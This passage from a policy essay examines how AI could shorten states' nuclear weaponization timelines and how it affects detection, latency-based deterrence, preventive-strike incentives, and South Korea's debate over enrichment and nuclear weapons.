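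The model's main gap for studying latency is that it has no variable for the time a state needs to build a weapon. It treats each attempt as detected or undetected at the moment it begins. A programme that governments find two years before completion counts the same as one they find a week before, and an undetected programme counts as a success even if it would have failed on its own. The model also uses a single detection score, although weaponization is much harder to detect than material production.

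The 12-month programme shows what a time variable would add. Suppose other governments have a 10 percent chance of finding it each month. To leave five months for their response, they have to find it in the first seven, and their chance of doing so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent. If AI cuts the programme to nine months, they have to find it in the first four, and the chance falls to 34 percent. Their monthly chance of detection is the same in both cases, so Allison and Herzog's index need not change. A latency estimate would reflect the lost months but not any fall in the monthly chance of detection, so an assessor would need both the estimate and the index.

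### What AI adds to detection

Governments and inspectors can use AI too. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and intelligence agencies use pattern recognition to look for suspicious purchases in trade, financial and shipping records.

AI already helps IAEA staff find relevant public information and review surveillance footage, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a report on a workshop with 30 outside experts. AI is well suited to reviewing the footage because IAEA cameras run around the clock and most of what they record is uneventful.

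Analysts also have more satellite images than they can examine alone. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) trained a model partly on pictures of well-known nuclear complexes and tested it on images of nuclear facilities from various sources. It found most of the target structures, with some false positives, and they expect it to save analysts a lot of work. But the model only outlines buildings, so an analyst still has to judge what goes on inside them, which is much easier for an enrichment plant than for a workshop.

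Even modestly faster detection and response could offset part of the time AI saves a weapons programme, without better cameras or new satellites. If footage waits two months for review and AI cuts the wait to two weeks, governments gain about six weeks of warning, half of the three months lost in the example. They could also plan their response in advance, so that it takes less than five months.

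According to the IAEA workshop, AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend the conclusions they reach about a state. Language models still make up plausible answers, and a false accusation could lead to sanctions or war. Models have improved since the workshop took place in January 2025, but a government accused of cheating would still demand evidence that people could check.

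Secret weapons programmes are rare, so there is also little data for training detection tools. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists the need for large, unbiased datasets and the risk of AI-faked satellite images among the main challenges. The rarity of real cases also causes false alarms, as it does for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, so even an accurate tool could flag many more innocent sites than real ones.

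Inspectors' lack of access to sites limits detection, and better analysis cannot fix that. Under the proposed nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia, inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at sites that the Saudi government has declared (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, but the IAEA began excavating there only in August 2026, after a new government let it in (Chehayeb and Alsayed, 2026, *UN watchdog excavates suspected Syrian nuclear site as Damascus pledges safeguards*).

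Governments are also slow to adopt detection tools that already exist, while a weapons team can start using a commercial model the day it comes out. Allison and Herzog warn that a promising algorithm may sit unused for years while officials worry about sovereignty, secrecy and validation. They propose a joint effort by governments, inspectorates and technology companies to speed up new detection tools.

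AI will probably help detection most where inspectors already have data, mainly on declared sites and nuclear material. It can help less in detecting weaponization, where there is less data to collect. These tools are therefore least likely to detect in time a state that already has the nuclear material it needs, which is also the state with the shortest remaining path to a weapon.

### Influence without a weapon

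A state can benefit from being close to a bomb even if it never builds one. In his 2024 book *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann argues that latency can deter an attack in several ways. The state can threaten to build a weapon if a rival provokes it, or to build one after an attack and retaliate later. A rival may also hold back because it is unsure whether the state already has one.

Speed matters most for the threat of later retaliation. If the state needs three years to build a bomb, a rival considering an attack can expect the war to be over by then, but if the state needs six months, the rival has to consider that the war might turn nuclear. AI that shortened the path would make this threat more believable, provided the rival knew about it and the state's scientists and material survived the first attack.

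In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe examines how a state can use the possibility of a bomb to win concessions from a stronger power, such as aid or security guarantees. The state has to convince that power that it could build the weapon and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. Its threat is empty if it has too little capability, but too much makes its promise to stop hard to believe, because it could go back on it at any time. Volpe finds that the best bargaining position lies around the point where a state is gaining the ability to make fissile material.

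If AI made weaponization much quicker, a state with fissile material would be closer to a bomb, which could strengthen its ability to deter others. A deal could become harder to reach, because the state's promise to stop would reassure the other side less and it would have to give up more, perhaps the material itself.

Iran's experience shows the risk of relying on latency for protection. By American estimates, Iran was within months of a weapon in June 2025, but Israel and the United States attacked it anyway, and attacked again in 2026. A capability meant to deter can become the reason for an attack if rivals believe they can destroy it before it produces a weapon. This one case does not refute Fuhrmann, who also finds that latency can provoke conflict.

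### The temptation to attack first

Shorter warning time also changes which responses are possible. Sanctions, negotiations and inspections usually take months to have an effect, while an air strike can take days. In the example, governments that needed five months for the slower methods could still use them with six months of warning. With only three months, an attack might be the only response that would work before the bomb was finished. AI could therefore make preventive attacks more likely even if no government became more aggressive.

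Governments would also have to act on weaker evidence. A leader with three months to decide instead of six has less time to learn whether a suspicious experiment is part of a weapons programme, and is more likely to be wrong. The disagreement between the United States and Israel in June 2025 was partly about how to interpret such evidence, because no one had shown that Iran's leader had ordered a bomb.

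Uncertainty about AI could prompt an attack even if AI saved no time. A nervous government may assume that a rival has gained six months when it has gained one, and attack because it thinks time has run out. Allison and Herzog make the related point that sudden shifts in the balance between hiding and finding could lead leaders to misjudge how long an opportunity or a danger will last.

Attacking a country's nuclear program can leave the attacker with less warning if that country later tries to build a weapon. The June 2025 strikes on Iran damaged its plants, but they also led to inspectors losing access to some of its key sites. If Iran tries to build a weapon, other governments may discover the effort later than they would have before the strikes.

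### South Korea's debate

South Korea has a large nuclear industry and a nuclear-armed neighbour, but no plant for making fissile material. Its politicians have argued for years about whether to rely on American protection, seek a larger role in it or build a bomb. The debate intensified in August 2026, when President Trump ordered the US military to scale back joint exercises with South Korea and called North Korea "unthreatening and respectful" (Sohn and Lee, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*, 2026). In September the parliamentary leader of the main opposition party said the party would look for ways to strengthen nuclear deterrence against the North (*PPP floor leader to seek ways to bolster nuclear deterrence*, The Korea Times, 2026).

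At a symposium in July, Narang, who worked on the alliance's nuclear planning as a Pentagon official, advised against a South Korean bomb. According to Sohn and Lee, he said it would bring long-term pain and risk, and that persuading North Korea to disarm is for now close to a delusion. He recommended stronger American protection, preferably with nuclear cruise missiles on American submarines. Sohn and Lee object that an option is not right just because it lies between two extremes. They want the allies to decide which American weapons are meant for Korea, where to keep them, and whether South Korean forces should help deliver them.

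A quieter negotiation over nuclear fuel would affect South Korea's latency more directly. When South Korea and the United States revised their civil nuclear agreement in 2015, South Korea asked for advance American consent to enrichment and reprocessing but did not get it (Kim, 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). In June 2026 the two countries began formal talks on carrying out the security and economic agreements from a summit the previous October (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By November, delays in promised investment were holding back the nuclear part (Ji, 2026, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*).

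The Saudi agreement has made the refusal harder to explain. The United States signed it in July 2026 and left open the possibility of enrichment on Saudi soil after a two-year study, though Trump added a new condition the next day. South Korea has a far larger nuclear industry than Saudi Arabia, and The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) demanded equal treatment.

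Volpe's trade-off appears in these talks. Eliot Kang, a former US nonproliferation official, warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the related negotiations over nuclear-powered submarines (Lee (2026), in *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). The more South Korean politicians mention a bomb, the harder it is for their diplomats to argue that the country wants enrichment only for fuel.

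Whether South Korea gets permission to enrich uranium would also determine how much AI matters, because faster weaponization would bring its first device forward only once it had its own fissile material. Permission would shorten its path by years, far more than anyone has shown AI could.

Dang (2026), *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, reports a CSIS survey which suggests that support for nuclear weapons in Japan or South Korea could rise quickly if the other country acquired them. Japan already has the plants and material that a weapons programme would need. If both countries could build a weapon within a year, each would have only months to check a rumour that the other was building one, and the United States would have no more time than that to dissuade them.
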